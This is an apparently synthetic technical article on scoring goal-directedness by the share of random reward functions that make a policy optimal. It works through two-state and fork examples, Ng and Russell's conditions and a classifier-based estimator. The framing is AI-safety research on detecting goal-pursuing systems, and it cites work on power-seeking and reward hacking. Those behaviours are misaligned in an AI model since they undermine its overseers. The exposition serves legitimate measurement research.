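# Scoring goal-directedness by the fraction of reward functions that make a policy optimal

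## Why every policy is optimal for some reward function

A system is goal-directed if its behaviour aims at some outcome. AI safety researchers want to measure goal-directedness because many accounts of how an advanced AI system could cause a catastrophe assume that the system pursues a goal its developers did not intend. Some proposed measures are based only on whether a system behaves as one with a goal would. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical rewards, researchers usually express a goal as a reward function. The obvious test is whether the system's behaviour is the best possible for some reward function.

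Every policy is optimal for some reward function, so meeting that condition doesn't show that a policy is goal-directed. A 2024 proposal tries to fix this by measuring the fraction of reward functions for which a policy is optimal and comparing it with the fraction for a random policy.

### States, policies and rewards

The usual model of an environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability of reaching each state after taking a given action in a given state. Textbooks also include a reward function, but it is left unspecified here because the question is which reward functions make a given behaviour optimal. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state, while a stochastic one may choose at random.

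Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, use an environment with only two states, 0 and 1, and two actions. From either state, one action leads to state 0 and the other leads to state 1. This allows four deterministic policies:

- Go to 0 heads for state 0 and remains there.
- Go to 1 does the same with state 1.
- Stay remains wherever it starts.
- Swap changes state at every step.

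A state reward assigns a number to each state, and the system collects that number at every step it spends there. A transition reward assigns a number to each move, counting a stay as a move from a state to itself. In the two-state environment, a state reward consists of two numbers and a transition reward consists of four.

Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. A reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). Skalse and colleagues set γ to 0.5, which makes this sum 2. The value of a policy from a given state is the expected total discounted reward from following the policy from that state.

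*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the standard definition of optimality. An action is optimal in a state if no other action there gives a higher value, assuming the best possible behaviour afterwards. A policy is optimal if it takes only optimal actions. At least one optimal policy always exists, and there may be several.

Suppose state 1 carries a reward of 1 and state 0 carries nothing. With γ at 0.5, the four policies have these values:

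| Policy | Value from state 0 | Value from state 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Go to 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Go to 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Stay | 0 | 2 |
| Swap | 2/3 | 4/3 |

Go to 1 is the only optimal policy. Stay does equally well from state 1 but collects nothing from state 0.

Whether a policy is optimal depends on the environment and the discount rate γ as well as on the reward. For example, staying in state 0 might give a reward of 1 per step, staying in state 1 a reward of 3, and moving between them a reward of 0. From state 0, the discounted return is then 1/(1 − γ) for staying put and 3γ/(1 − γ) for moving to state 1 and staying there. Moving is better when γ exceeds one third, so the optimal policy is Go to 1 at γ = 0.5 and Stay at γ = 0.2.

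### Two constructions that fit any policy

The simplest way to make a policy optimal is to give every state the same reward, c. Every policy then has the value c/(1 − γ), so all of them are optimal.

This problem is familiar from inverse reinforcement learning, the task of working out a reward function from observed behaviour. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction to the field, lists the reward that is zero everywhere among the "silly" solutions that always fit. According to *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), researchers have known since they first formulated the task that no single experiment can rule out a constant reward. An agent with a constant reward has no reason to prefer any behaviour, so it may happen to act exactly like an agent with a real goal.

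Banning constant rewards does not solve the problem, because some rewards that vary also make every policy optimal. In the two-state environment with γ at 0.5, suppose the reward is 0.5 for moving from 0 to 1, −1 for moving from 1 to 0, −0.5 for staying in 1 and 0 for staying in 0. Every policy then has the value 0 from state 0 and −1 from state 1, even though the rewards seem to favor state 1, because later penalties cancel the gain from entering state 1 after discounting. Skalse and colleagues call a reward function trivial if it gives all the policies under consideration the same value, which covers both constant rewards and this example.

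The second construction works even if all trivial rewards are excluded. Skalse and colleagues prove in one line that any policy in any environment is optimal for some reward function. The reward is 0 for every action the policy would take in a given state and −1 for every other action. No policy can have a value above zero, and the chosen policy has a value of zero because it never receives −1, so it is optimal. If it is deterministic, it is also the only optimal policy, because any other policy receives −1 in some state.

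Swap, which looks the least purposeful of the four policies, is optimal when staying in either state has a reward of −1 and moving has a reward of 0. Swap then has a value of 0 from both states, and Stay has a value of −2 from both. Go to 0 and Go to 1 each have a value of −1 from one state and −2 from the other. Swap remains optimal even if we separately raise or lower each of the four rewards by up to a quarter.

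The construction is weaker for stochastic policies. It assigns a reward of 0 to every action that the policy takes with positive probability, so any other policy that takes only those actions is also optimal. If a policy takes each of the two actions with probability 1/2 in both states, the construction penalises no action, and the reward is zero everywhere.

### Why the definition fails

If "goal-directed" means "optimal for some reward function", then every policy in every environment is goal-directed, and an observer learns nothing about a system from being told that it meets the definition. For example, a robot that took its actions from a table filled in by rolling dice would move without purpose, but the second construction would still supply a reward function for which that table is the only optimal policy.

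Inverse reinforcement learning is possible despite this difficulty. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) described the full set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, and they treated the excess of solutions, which they called degeneracy, as a key issue in every version of the task. They assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal for some reward function and tried to identify that function. A test for goal-directedness cannot start from that assumption, because that is what it is meant to test.

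The same point has come up in a debate about whether advanced AI will be goal-directed. According to coherence arguments, an agent must act as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function, or else make choices that leave it worse off by its own standards. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes how these arguments have been used to predict goal-directed AI, and names Rohin Shah among the critics of that reasoning. Shah's objection uses a version of the second construction, in which utility is 1 whenever the agent does what its policy prescribes after a given history, and 0 otherwise. Every agent maximises the utility function built this way from its own policy, even an agent that only twitches. Grace disagrees with Shah's conclusion and argues that coherence arguments do imply a force for goal-directed behaviour.

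One natural objection is that a goal should concern outcomes, so rewards for the actions themselves shouldn't count. This has some force, because with state rewards alone, Stay and Swap are optimal in the two-state environment only if both states carry the same reward. Both states offer the same two destinations, so if one destination is better, an optimal policy goes there from either state. Stay and Swap each go to a different destination from each state. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) describes a similar approach by John Wentworth, who counts a policy as coherent in the long term if some assignment of values to states fits it with no payoffs along the way. Swap fails this test because moving from 0 to 1 implies that state 1 is worth more, and moving back implies the opposite.

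However, the restriction rules out sensible goals along with contrived ones. If moving uses up fuel, for example, Stay may be the right policy. The restriction's effect also depends on how the modeller defines the states. If each state includes the last move, a state reward can penalise moves, and the second construction works again.

### From "some" to "how many"

The first of two more general repairs is to ask how simple the reward function is. The reward function in the second construction restates the policy, so writing it down takes as much information as writing down the policy. An environment with ten states and four actions has 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, deterministic policies, and the construction supplies a different reward function for each one. If a much simpler reward function also fits the policy, attributing a goal to the policy helps explain its behavior.

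The second repair is to measure what fraction of reward functions make a policy optimal. If the reward for each action in each state is drawn independently and uniformly between −1 and 1, the chance of drawing a trivial reward is zero in any environment where the choice of action makes a difference, so the first construction no longer affects the fraction. The second construction still contributes, but by the same amount for every deterministic policy. Any such policy is optimal for the reward function that gives 0.5 to its own actions and −0.5 to all others, and it remains optimal if each reward shifts by up to (1 − γ)/2, which is a quarter in the Swap example. Every deterministic policy therefore has a block of reward functions that make it optimal, and all the blocks are the same size. If one policy is optimal for more reward functions than another, the difference must come from outside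 these blocks, and it reflects something about the policy and its environment.

The counting repair comes from *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments* (Xu, Ngo and Soto, 2024), posted on the forum LessWrong in March 2024. The post starts from the problem that every policy is optimal for some reward function, and it treats simplicity as a promising answer. A further complication is that many reward functions may favour the same policy, and one reward function may leave several policies tied for best. The post therefore compares two ways of drawing a policy at random. The first draws directly from the set of all policies. The second draws a reward function, then draws from the policies that are optimal for it. The measure is a policy's probability under the second method divided by its probability under the first. The second method can give simple reward functions more weight,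 so the counting repair is compatible with the simplicity repair, and the post tries the measure with and without that weighting.

They credit much of the method to earlier work by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who studied what optimal policies have in common across a distribution of reward functions. They deliberately write that a policy is "optimal for" a reward function rather than "optimizing for" it, because the measure involves no assumptions about what happens inside the system.

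A follow-up post in spring 2024 moved from randomly generated MDPs to Taxi, a small game in which a driver picks up and delivers passengers. Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera then wrote the October 2024 paper, which adds experiments on a language model, and presented it as a poster at a workshop of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference.

In the first post, Xu, Ngo and Soto call this quantity coherence, and admit that they use the word in an unusual way. The follow-up post calls a policy goal-directed if it resembles policies that are optimal for reward functions in general, and coherent if it resembles policies that are optimal for sparse ones, which reward only a few states or moves. In their paper, Xu and Rivera call their measure only "goal-directedness". They keep "coherence" for an agent's ability not to contradict itself in pursuit of a goal, and treat "agency" as a broader term with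 connotations from psychology and economics. The first post and the paper use the same underlying ratio, so results from one apply to the other.

Xu, Ngo and Soto hoped developers could one day track a frontier model's coherence as it trains, and stop training when it reached a certain level. Xu and Rivera hoped refined versions of the method could show whether current training techniques tend to produce the goal-pursuing systems described in scenarios of catastrophic AI risk.

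## The set of reward functions for which a policy is optimal

Ng and Russell showed in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* that, when rewards depend only on the state, a policy is optimal for exactly the reward functions that satisfy a list of linear inequalities. The set of these functions therefore has a simple shape, and in small environments we can work out by hand what fraction of all reward functions it contains.

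### Ng and Russell's condition

A deterministic policy π is optimal if and only if the state reward R satisfies

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0 for every action a.

The symbols have these meanings:

- R is a column of numbers, one for each state.
- P_π is a matrix of transition probabilities. Its row for state s holds the probability of each next state when the system follows the policy in s.
- P_a is the same matrix for a system that takes action a in every state.
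- I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, expand the factor (I − γP_π)⁻¹ as the sum I + γP_π + γ²P_π² + …, where the γᵗ term gives the probability of being in each state after t steps, discounted t times. Each row of the sum is therefore the policy's visit distribution from one starting state, meaning the expected discounted number of visits to every state. Multiplying the sum by R gives the value of each state under the policy. Multiplying those values by P_π − P_a gives, for each state, the expected value of the next state under the policy's action minus the expected value under action a.

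The lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Oh) derive the condition from the definition of optimality. Taking action a in state s and then following the policy is worth R(s) plus γ times the expected value of the next state. R(s) is the same for every action, so it drops out when actions are compared. Checking one deviation at a time is enough, because a policy is optimal if no single change of action can improve it.

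In the two-state environment with γ at 0.5, the inverse matrix for Go to 1 has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 2). From state 0, the policy visits state 0 once and then makes ½ + ¼ + … = 1 discounted visit to state 1. From state 1, it makes two discounted visits to state 1. If the two states carry rewards r₀ and r₁, the values are r₀ + r₁ and 2r₁. The only other action leads to state 0, so the condition in both states is 2r₁ − (r₀ + r₁) ≥ 0, or r₁ ≥ r₀. The same steps give the other rows of this table, where the shares assume that r₀ and r₁ are independent draws from one continuous distribution:

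| Policy | Value from state 0 | Value from state 1 | Optimal when | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to 0 | 2r₀ | r₀ + r₁ | r₀ ≥ r₁ | 1/2 |
| Go to 1 | r₀ + r₁ | 2r₁ | r₁ ≥ r₀ | 1/2 |
| Stay | 2r₀ | 2r₁ | r₀ = r₁ | 0 |
| Swap | (4r₀ + 2r₁)/3 | (2r₀ + 4r₁)/3 | r₀ = r₁ | 0 |

Dong and Wang (2024), in *Towards Generalized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add that a policy is the only optimal one if and only if the inequalities hold strictly for every action except the policy's own, whose comparison with itself always gives zero. Go to 1 meets this condition whenever r₁ is greater than r₀, while Stay and Swap never meet it.

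With transition rewards, the immediate reward depends on the action, so it no longer cancels out of the inequalities. Each inequality gains a term for the difference in immediate reward but remains linear in the rewards.

### Why the solutions form a cone

If two reward functions satisfy the inequalities, so do their sum and any positive multiple of either, so the set of solutions is a convex cone. *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments* draws rewards between −1 and 1 on the grounds that scale is irrelevant. That justifies the width of the range but not a uniform distribution within it.

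Adding the same constant to the reward in every state also leaves the same policies optimal, because it shifts every value by the same amount and preserves the differences between next-state values. Every policy's cone therefore contains all the constant reward functions, positive and negative, and the cones of different policies always intersect.

In Komanduru and Honorio's geometric description of the cone, each inequality cuts reward space in half along a flat boundary through the origin, and the solutions are the reward functions on the allowed side of every cut. There is one cut for each state and each alternative action, so an environment with ten states and four actions has up to 30. Komanduru and Honorio distinguish three cases: only the zero reward solves the inequalities, some non-zero rewards solve them but none makes the policy strictly optimal, or some solution makes the policy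 strictly optimal. The first case can't occur, because a constant reward of 1 always solves the inequalities. Stay and Swap are examples of the second case, and Go to 0 and Go to 1 are examples of the third.

Inverse reinforcement learning usually needs only one reward function from the cone. Ng and Russell's linear program, as Dong and Wang present it, favors a large gap in value between the policy's action and the next-best action, and penalizes large rewards. The share depends on the size of the whole cone under the reward prior, which is harder to compute.

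### Policies as corners of a polytope

The way the cones of different policies fit together is easiest to see if the policies are drawn as points. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, represent each policy by the discounted number of times it takes each action in each state. A policy's expected return is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the matching reward, so it is linear in the counts. The points for all policies, including stochastic ones, fill a polytope, a flat-sided shape whose corners come from deterministic policies. Its dimension is the number of states times one less than the number of actions.

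For the two-state environment that dimension is two, so the polytope is a polygon. The table below gives the point for each of the four deterministic policies, with γ = 0.5 and an equal chance of starting in either state. The last two columns give the angle at each corner and the policy's share of reward functions when the four transition rewards are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero.

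| Policy | Stay in 0 | Move 0 to 1 | Move 1 to 0 | Stay in 1 | Angle | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 77.4° | 28.5% |
| Go to 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 77.4° | 28.5% |
| Stay | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 131.8° | 13.4% |
| Swap | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 73.4° | 29.6% |

The four points are the corners of a quadrilateral, with Stay opposite Swap. A reward function corresponds to a direction in the plane, and the optimal policy is the corner farthest in that direction. Each corner is farthest for a range of directions, called its normal cone. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) describe the set of rewards that fit an observed policy as the normal cone at the policy's point, and they fix the scale by requiring the rewards to be non-negative and add up to one.

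In two dimensions, the normal cone at a corner spans 180° minus the corner's angle, so a sharper corner has a wider cone. With independent, normally distributed rewards, all directions are equally likely, so each corner's share of reward functions is its cone's angle divided by 360°. The cone angles are the quadrilateral's exterior angles, which add up to 360° as in any convex polygon, so the four shares add up to one.

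Swap has the largest share of the four, although it looks the least purposeful. Stay is optimal when twice the reward for staying in 0 is at least the reward for moving from 0 to 1 plus the reward for staying in 1, and the mirror-image condition holds in state 1. A high reward for staying in 1 makes the first condition harder to meet and the second easier. Swap also has two conditions, but a high reward for either move makes both easier to meet.

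With state rewards, only the number of visits to each state matters, so the quadrilateral collapses onto a line segment. Go to 0, with 1.5 visits to state 0 and 0.5 to state 1, is at one end, and Go to 1 is at the other. Stay and Swap both make one visit to each state, so they are at the midpoint. The midpoint of a segment is not the single farthest point in any direction, so both policies have a share of zero in the earlier table.

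### Why the shares add up to one

The same reasoning works in any number of dimensions. Every reward function has at least one optimal deterministic policy, so the cones cover all of reward space. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) prove in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* that the cones also hardly overlap. Two different visit distributions have equal value only for reward functions on a flat boundary between them, and that boundary has probability zero under a continuous reward prior. The shares of all deterministic policies therefore add up to one.

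Ties can still have positive probability in two situations. If two actions in a state have identical effects and rewards, policies that differ only in that choice have the same cone, and random tie-breaking splits the cone's probability between them. If the prior sets many rewards to exactly zero, groups of policies can tie. Random tie-breaking keeps the total probability at one in both cases, though it can assign some probability to a policy that is never strictly optimal.

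Turner and colleagues call a visit distribution non-dominated if some reward function and discount rate make it strictly better than every other visit distribution from the same starting state. In their example, an agent alternates between two states when it could stay in either. Alternating, as Swap does, is never strictly best, so it is dominated. With γ = 0.5 and a start in state 0, Swap's visits are one third of Go to 0's plus two thirds of Go to 1's, and its value is the same weighted average of theirs. That average can't exceed both of their values, so Swap is optimal only when the other two tie.

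Under a continuous prior on state rewards, a policy has a share of zero if its visit distribution from at least one state is dominated. The converse is false, and Stay is a counterexample. From either state, staying there is strictly best if that state has the larger reward, so neither of Stay's visit distributions is dominated. But no reward function makes staying strictly best from both states.

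Chance in the environment can have the same effect. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) studies how one party can influence another's behaviour by adding rewards. In one example, an agent in a small grid can go up towards a goal worth 2, go down towards a goal worth 3, or go right, which sends it to either route with equal probability. Extra rewards x₁ and x₂ lie on the upper and lower routes. Going right is optimal only if the two routes are worth the same, which requires x₁ = x₂ + 1. The pairs that satisfy this equation form a line with no area, while going up is optimal for every pair with x₁ ≥ x₂ + 1. The policy that goes right is deterministic, but drawing x₁ and x₂ at random from a continuous distribution would almost never make it optimal.

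### The shares in a fork

A slightly larger example shows how unequal shares can arise even when the prior treats all states alike. From a starting state, going left leads to a terminal state T0, where the system remains forever. Going right leads to a junction, where the system can go to either of two more terminal states, T1 and T2. A deterministic policy must specify both choices, even if it goes left and never reaches the junction, so there are four policies.

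Suppose all state rewards are independent draws from one continuous distribution. Write r₀, r₁ and r₂ for the rewards at the terminal states and r_J for the reward at the junction. Going left is better when

r₀ > (1 − γ)r_J + γ × max(r₁, r₂).

At γ = 0.99, the junction's reward has a weight of only 1 per cent. As γ approaches 1, it stops mattering, and the ranking of the three terminal rewards decides the optimal policy. All six rankings are equally likely:

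| Terminal states, best to worst | First move | Choice at the junction |
|---|---|---|
| T0, T1, T2 | Left | T1 |
| T0, T2, T1 | Left | T2 |
| T1, T0, T2 | Right | T1 |
| T1, T2, T0 | Right | T1 |
| T2, T0, T1 | Right | T2 |
| T2, T1, T0 | Right | T2 |

Each policy that goes left appears once, for a share of 1/6, and each policy that goes right appears twice, for a share of 1/3. These shares don't depend on the shape of the distribution, because only the order of the rewards matters.

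In the polytope picture, the three terminal states give three visit distributions from the starting state, and each is best with probability 1/3. The two policies that go left share one of these distributions, so they split its 1/3 between them. They would still split it if a policy only had to be optimal from the starting state, because they would tie whenever T0 was best, and random tie-breaking would give each 1/6.

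Going right is optimal for two thirds of reward functions because it leaves two options open. Turner and colleagues' theorems generalise this tendency. The fraction also depends on the discount rate γ. When γ is close to 0, the system compares r₀ with the junction's own reward, and each of the four policies is optimal for 1/4 of reward functions.

### Why direct counting becomes too expensive

The obvious way to estimate a share in a larger environment is to draw many reward functions, solve each one, and count how often the policy is optimal. *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments* uses environments with ten states and four actions, which gives about a million deterministic policies. Their shares add up to one, so the average share is about one in a million. After a million draws, a policy with an average share has a 37 per cent chance of never having been optimal, in which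 case the count can't distinguish it from a policy whose share is zero. Estimating an average share with a standard error of 10 per cent of the share takes about 100 occurrences, or roughly 100 million draws.

That is feasible for one policy in one environment of this size. With Ng and Russell's condition, a program does not have to solve for the optimal policy at every draw. It can compute the matrix that multiplies R once, since the matrix stays the same, and then check up to 30 inequalities for each new reward function. But the work has to be repeated for every other policy and environment, and it grows exponentially with the number of states. Twenty states with four actions allow about a trillion policies, and the same precision would take around 100 trillion draws. Wu and colleagues face the same growth in their own problem, and judge that going through the regions of reward space policy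 by policy may be impractical.

Near-ties are also a problem. The post describes a policy that earns a high reward for going from B to C and can reach B from A by two equally good paths. A tiny change to the rewards on one path makes more than half of the previously optimal policies suboptimal. Exact ties have probability zero under a continuous prior, but near-ties occur, and a solver with limited numerical precision may return the wrong policy when they do.

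Xu and Ngo therefore estimate the ratio without counting. They train a classifier to tell policies drawn uniformly at random from policies obtained by solving random reward functions, then use Bayes' theorem to convert the classifier's probability for a given policy into an estimate of the ratio.

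## Comparing a policy's share with that of a random policy

Whether a policy's share is large depends on how many policies the environment allows. In the fork, which has four policies, a share of 1/6 is below average. In an environment with ten states and four actions, the same share would be about 175,000 times the average. Xu and Rivera therefore divide a policy's share by the probability of drawing that policy at random.

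### The score

Their measure of goal-directedness is

G(π) = P(π | URS) / P(π | UPS).

The numerator is the policy's share when the rewards are independent draws from a uniform distribution, a procedure that Xu and Rivera call uniform reward sampling (URS). The denominator is the probability of obtaining π by uniform policy sampling (UPS), which means choosing an action for each state independently, with equal chances for all actions. With |S| states and |A| actions in each, there are |A|^|S| deterministic policies, all equally likely under UPS, so

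G(π) = P(π | URS) × |A|^|S|.

If some states offer more actions than others, the number of policies is the product of the number of actions in each state. In the fork, each of the four policies has a UPS probability of 1/4. When γ is close to 1, each policy that goes left has a share of 1/6 and scores 4 × 1/6 = 2/3, while each policy that goes right has a share of 1/3 and scores 4/3. When γ is close to 0, all four shares are 1/4 and every policy scores 1.

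The two-state environment also has four policies. With state rewards, Go to 0 and Go to 1 score 2, while Stay and Swap score 0. With transition rewards drawn from a normal distribution, the scores are 1.18 for Swap, 1.14 for Go to 0 and Go to 1, and 0.54 for Stay.

A score of 1 means that solving random reward functions produces the policy as often as choosing actions at random does. The average score over all policies is always 1, because the shares add up to one, so some policies can score above 1 only if others score below it. Xu and Rivera give the range of G as zero to infinity, but in a finite environment G can't exceed the number of policies, since no share is larger than one. This limit is 4 in the fork and 1,048,576 in an environment with ten states and four actions, so a score of 3 means something different in each.

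*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) also uses random behaviour as a reference point, scoring it 0 and an agent that makes full use of its capabilities 1. This scale requires a specified task, because it compares how well the agent performs the task with how well it could, whereas G requires only a distribution of reward functions.

### Turning the score into a classification problem

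Counting how often a policy is optimal becomes too expensive in all but the smallest environments. Xu and Rivera avoid it with a thought experiment. Flip a fair coin, draw a policy by URS if it lands heads and by UPS if it lands tails, and then show someone the policy but not the coin. Let p be the probability that the coin landed heads, given that the policy is π. By Bayes' theorem,

p = ½P(π | URS) / [½P(π | URS) + ½P(π | UPS)].

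The halves cancel. Dividing the top and bottom by P(π | UPS) gives

p = G / (G + 1).

It follows that 1 − p = 1/(G + 1), and therefore

G = p / (1 − p).

The score is the odds that the policy came from URS. In the fork, the numbers are:

| First move | Share of each policy | UPS probability | p | G = p/(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1/6 | 1/4 | 2/5 | 2/3 |
| Right | 1/3 | 1/4 | 4/7 | 4/3 |

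A classifier can estimate p, the fraction of the appearances of π that come from URS. It is trained on policies from both procedures, each labelled with its origin. If the classifier outputs c for π, its average logistic loss over those appearances is −p log c − (1 − p) log(1 − c). This is smallest when c = p, so a classifier that minimises the loss outputs the true probability that π came from URS.

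Physicists use the same identity to compare simulated particle collisions. Coelho Lopes de Sá and Sandesara (2026), in *Simulation-Based Inference and Unbinned Asimov Construction with Hybrid Neural Density Estimation*, note that the ratio is exact only if the classifier is optimal, and that unequal numbers of training examples require a correction. With three URS policies for every UPS policy, for example, the odds come out three times too high. If the training data come from many environments, both procedures need the same mix of environments, since otherwise the classifier could tell the policies apart partly by their environments. Xu and Rivera meet this condition by generating random environments, solving half of them and drawing random policies for the rest.

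The identity removes the need to count only if the classifier generalises. A classifier that memorised its training data would output the fraction of each policy's appearances that came from URS, which is the same as counting. In 10,000 random draws from a million policies, most policies that appear do so only once, so nearly all the estimated scores would be zero or infinite. If certain patterns of behaviour are more common among URS policies, a classifier can learn them and rate a policy that was absent from its training data. The accuracy of that estimate depends on how far policies with similar patterns have similar scores.

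The estimated scores can be partly checked. The true scores average 1 over UPS policies, so the estimates should too. Coelho Lopes de Sá and Sandesara rescale their ratios to meet the equivalent condition, but warn that rescaling doesn't correct errors for particular inputs. They also recommend reweighting, which for policies would mean weighting each UPS policy by its estimated score and testing whether the weighted sample resembles the URS policies.

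A classifier may also rank policies correctly while giving the wrong probabilities. *Approximating Likelihood Ratios with Calibrated Discriminative Classifiers* (2015) proves that any quantity that always rises, or always falls, with the true ratio preserves that ratio. A researcher could therefore group new policies by the classifier's output and divide each group's frequency under URS by its frequency under UPS.

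### Classifiers that use only features of the policy

Xu and Rivera's classifiers for small environments mostly take a few features as input, such as whether the policy stays put in a given state. Many policies can have the same features, and the classifier has to give all of them the same score.

For features f, the best possible classifier estimates P(f | URS)/P(f | UPS). The numerator is the sum of the shares of all policies with those features, and the denominator is the sum of their UPS probabilities. Each share equals the policy's score G times its UPS probability, so the ratio is the average of G over random policies with those features. Taufiq, Cornish and colleagues (2023) prove the same relation in *Marginal Density Ratio for Off-Policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits*, for the problem of predicting how well one policy would perform from data logged under another.

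The accuracy of the estimate can depend heavily on the choice of features. If the only feature in the fork is the first move, the classifier loses no information about the scores, because both policies that go left score 2/3 and both that go right score 4/3. If the only feature is the choice at the junction, each group contains one policy that scores 2/3 and one that scores 4/3, so both groups average 1. Then p is 1/2 for every policy, and the classifier does no better than chance even though the true scores differ by a factor of two.

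Discarding information about policies can never make the two sets look more different than they are, as Taufiq and colleagues prove for a broad family of measures of difference. A classifier's failure to tell the sets apart could therefore mean either that it has the wrong features or that the two procedures produce similar policies. Recoding a policy without losing information is harmless because any one-to-one transformation preserves the density ratio, as *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) points out.

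If a classifier is trained on data from many environments and its features leave out some details of the environment, its output also averages over environments. The output for a policy then describes what is typical of random policies with those features, which may be far from that policy's score in its own environment.

### Allowing for near-optimal policies

Real agents are never exactly optimal for any non-trivial reward function, as Xu and Rivera acknowledge. A policy that comes close to the optimum for thousands of reward functions but never reaches it has a share of zero and a score of zero. They propose a procedure that gives such policies some credit:

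1. Draw a reward function.
2. Draw a tolerance ε between 0 and 1.
3. Draw a policy whose expected reward is within ε of the optimum, for example by stopping the training of a learning system early.

UPS fits the same scheme, as the special case of a reward that is zero everywhere.

The procedure leaves several choices open, including how to define the tolerance. *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments* uses a percentage: the policy must achieve m per cent of the optimal expected reward, with m usually high. This can fail when rewards can be negative. If the best attainable value is −2, for example, 90 per cent of it is −1.8, which no policy can reach. A fixed margin ε below the optimum avoids this problem, but its strictness depends on the scale of the returns. With rewards between −1 and 1, returns lie between −10 and 10 at γ = 0.9 and between −100 and 100 at γ = 0.99, so the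 same ε is ten times stricter relative to the range in the second case.

Xu and Rivera also call the resulting policy "ε-greedy". That term usually refers to a policy that takes a random action with probability ε, and such a policy can fall far more than ε short of optimal if one wrong move is disastrous. Early stopping has a different weakness, since training may reach some near-optimal policies much more easily than others. Such biases make it difficult to draw uniformly from the near-optimal set, as acknowledged in the post.

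A looser tolerance makes the procedure more like UPS and moves all scores towards 1, as the fork shows. Suppose rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, γ is close to 1, and only the value from the starting state matters. Values are multiplied by 1 − γ so that they also lie between 0 and 1. A policy's value is then almost exactly the reward of the terminal state where it ends up. If ε is 0.1 and the third step chooses uniformly among the near-optimal policies, each policy that goes left has a probability of 18.25 per cent and each that goes right has 31.75 per cent. The scores are 0.73 and 1.27, compared with 2/3 and 4/3 at zero tolerance. If ε is uniform between 0 and 1, the scores are 8/9 and 10/9.

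### Share and coverage

Xu and Rivera describe a goal-directed policy as one that is near-optimal for many reward functions. Taken literally, this describes the policy's coverage, which is the probability that it is near-optimal for a randomly drawn reward function. Their formula instead uses the policy's share, which is the probability that the sampling procedure returns it. The two can rank policies differently because share depends on how many other policies are near-optimal for the same reward functions. If three policies are near-optimal for a reward function, the procedure returns each of them a third of the time, but the reward function counts fully towards the coverage of all three. Shares therefore add up to one, while coverages add up to the average number of near-optimal policies per reward function.

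In the fork, with the same assumptions as before, a policy that ends in T0 is near-optimal if neither r₁ nor r₂ exceeds r₀ + ε. For a given value x of r₀, the probability of this is (x + ε)² while x + ε is below 1, and 1 beyond that point. Averaging over x from 0 to 1 gives

coverage = (1 − ε³)/3 + ε = 1/3 + ε − ε³/3.

At ε = 0.1 this is 0.433. The calculation is the same for T1 and T2. Each of the four policies ends in one of the three terminal states, so all four have the same coverage, which is therefore also the average for a random policy. Dividing a policy's coverage by that average, as G does with shares, gives every policy a score of 1.

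The share-based scores differ because two of the four policies end in T0. UPS leads to T0 half the time, but T0 is the best terminal state for only a third of reward functions, so its score is (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3. UPS leads to T1 a quarter of the time, and T1 is also best for a third of reward functions, so its score is (1/3)/(1/4) = 4/3. The share-based score therefore depends on how many policies produce the same behaviour, whereas coverage depends only on how many reward functions the behaviour is optimal for, which is the same for each terminal state.

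Going right regains its advantage when we compare actions instead of whole policies. At ε = 0.1, at least one policy that goes right is near-optimal for 75.7 per cent of reward functions, while at least one that goes left is near-optimal for 43.3 per cent. Turner and colleagues define an action's optimality probability in this way at zero tolerance, as the probability that at least one optimal policy takes it. In the dissertation *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner extended the definition to near-optimal policies and proved that if one action has a strictly higher optimality probability than another, the order stays the same for small enough ε. The dissertation adds that these results concern only whether a suitable near-optimal policy exists. An agent that only has to follow a near-optimal policy may take the favoured action less often, depending on how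 it chooses among such policies.

Coverage also depends on where one judges the policy. A policy that goes left never reaches the junction, so a poor choice there costs nothing from the starting state. If the policy has to be near-optimal from the junction as well, going left and then choosing badly no longer qualifies:

| Tolerance ε | Coverage, judged from the start only (all policies) | Coverage, judged from every state (left / right) | Ratio to random average, judged from every state (left / right) |
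|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.167 / 0.333 | 0.67 / 1.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.433 | 0.271 / 0.433 | 0.77 / 1.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.792 | 0.708 / 0.792 | 0.94 / 1.06 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |

At zero tolerance, judging from every state makes coverage equal to the share, because ties have probability zero.

As ε grows, every policy's coverage tends to 1 in any environment. With rewards between 0 and 1, a policy's return is at most 1/(1 − γ) below the optimum, so every policy is within ε of optimal for every reward function once ε reaches that value. With unbounded rewards, the shortfall is still finite for each reward function, so the fraction of reward functions for which it exceeds ε tends to 0. A randomly chosen policy would then be near-optimal for almost every reward function. Coverage can distinguish policies only if ε is small compared with the differences in value between them.

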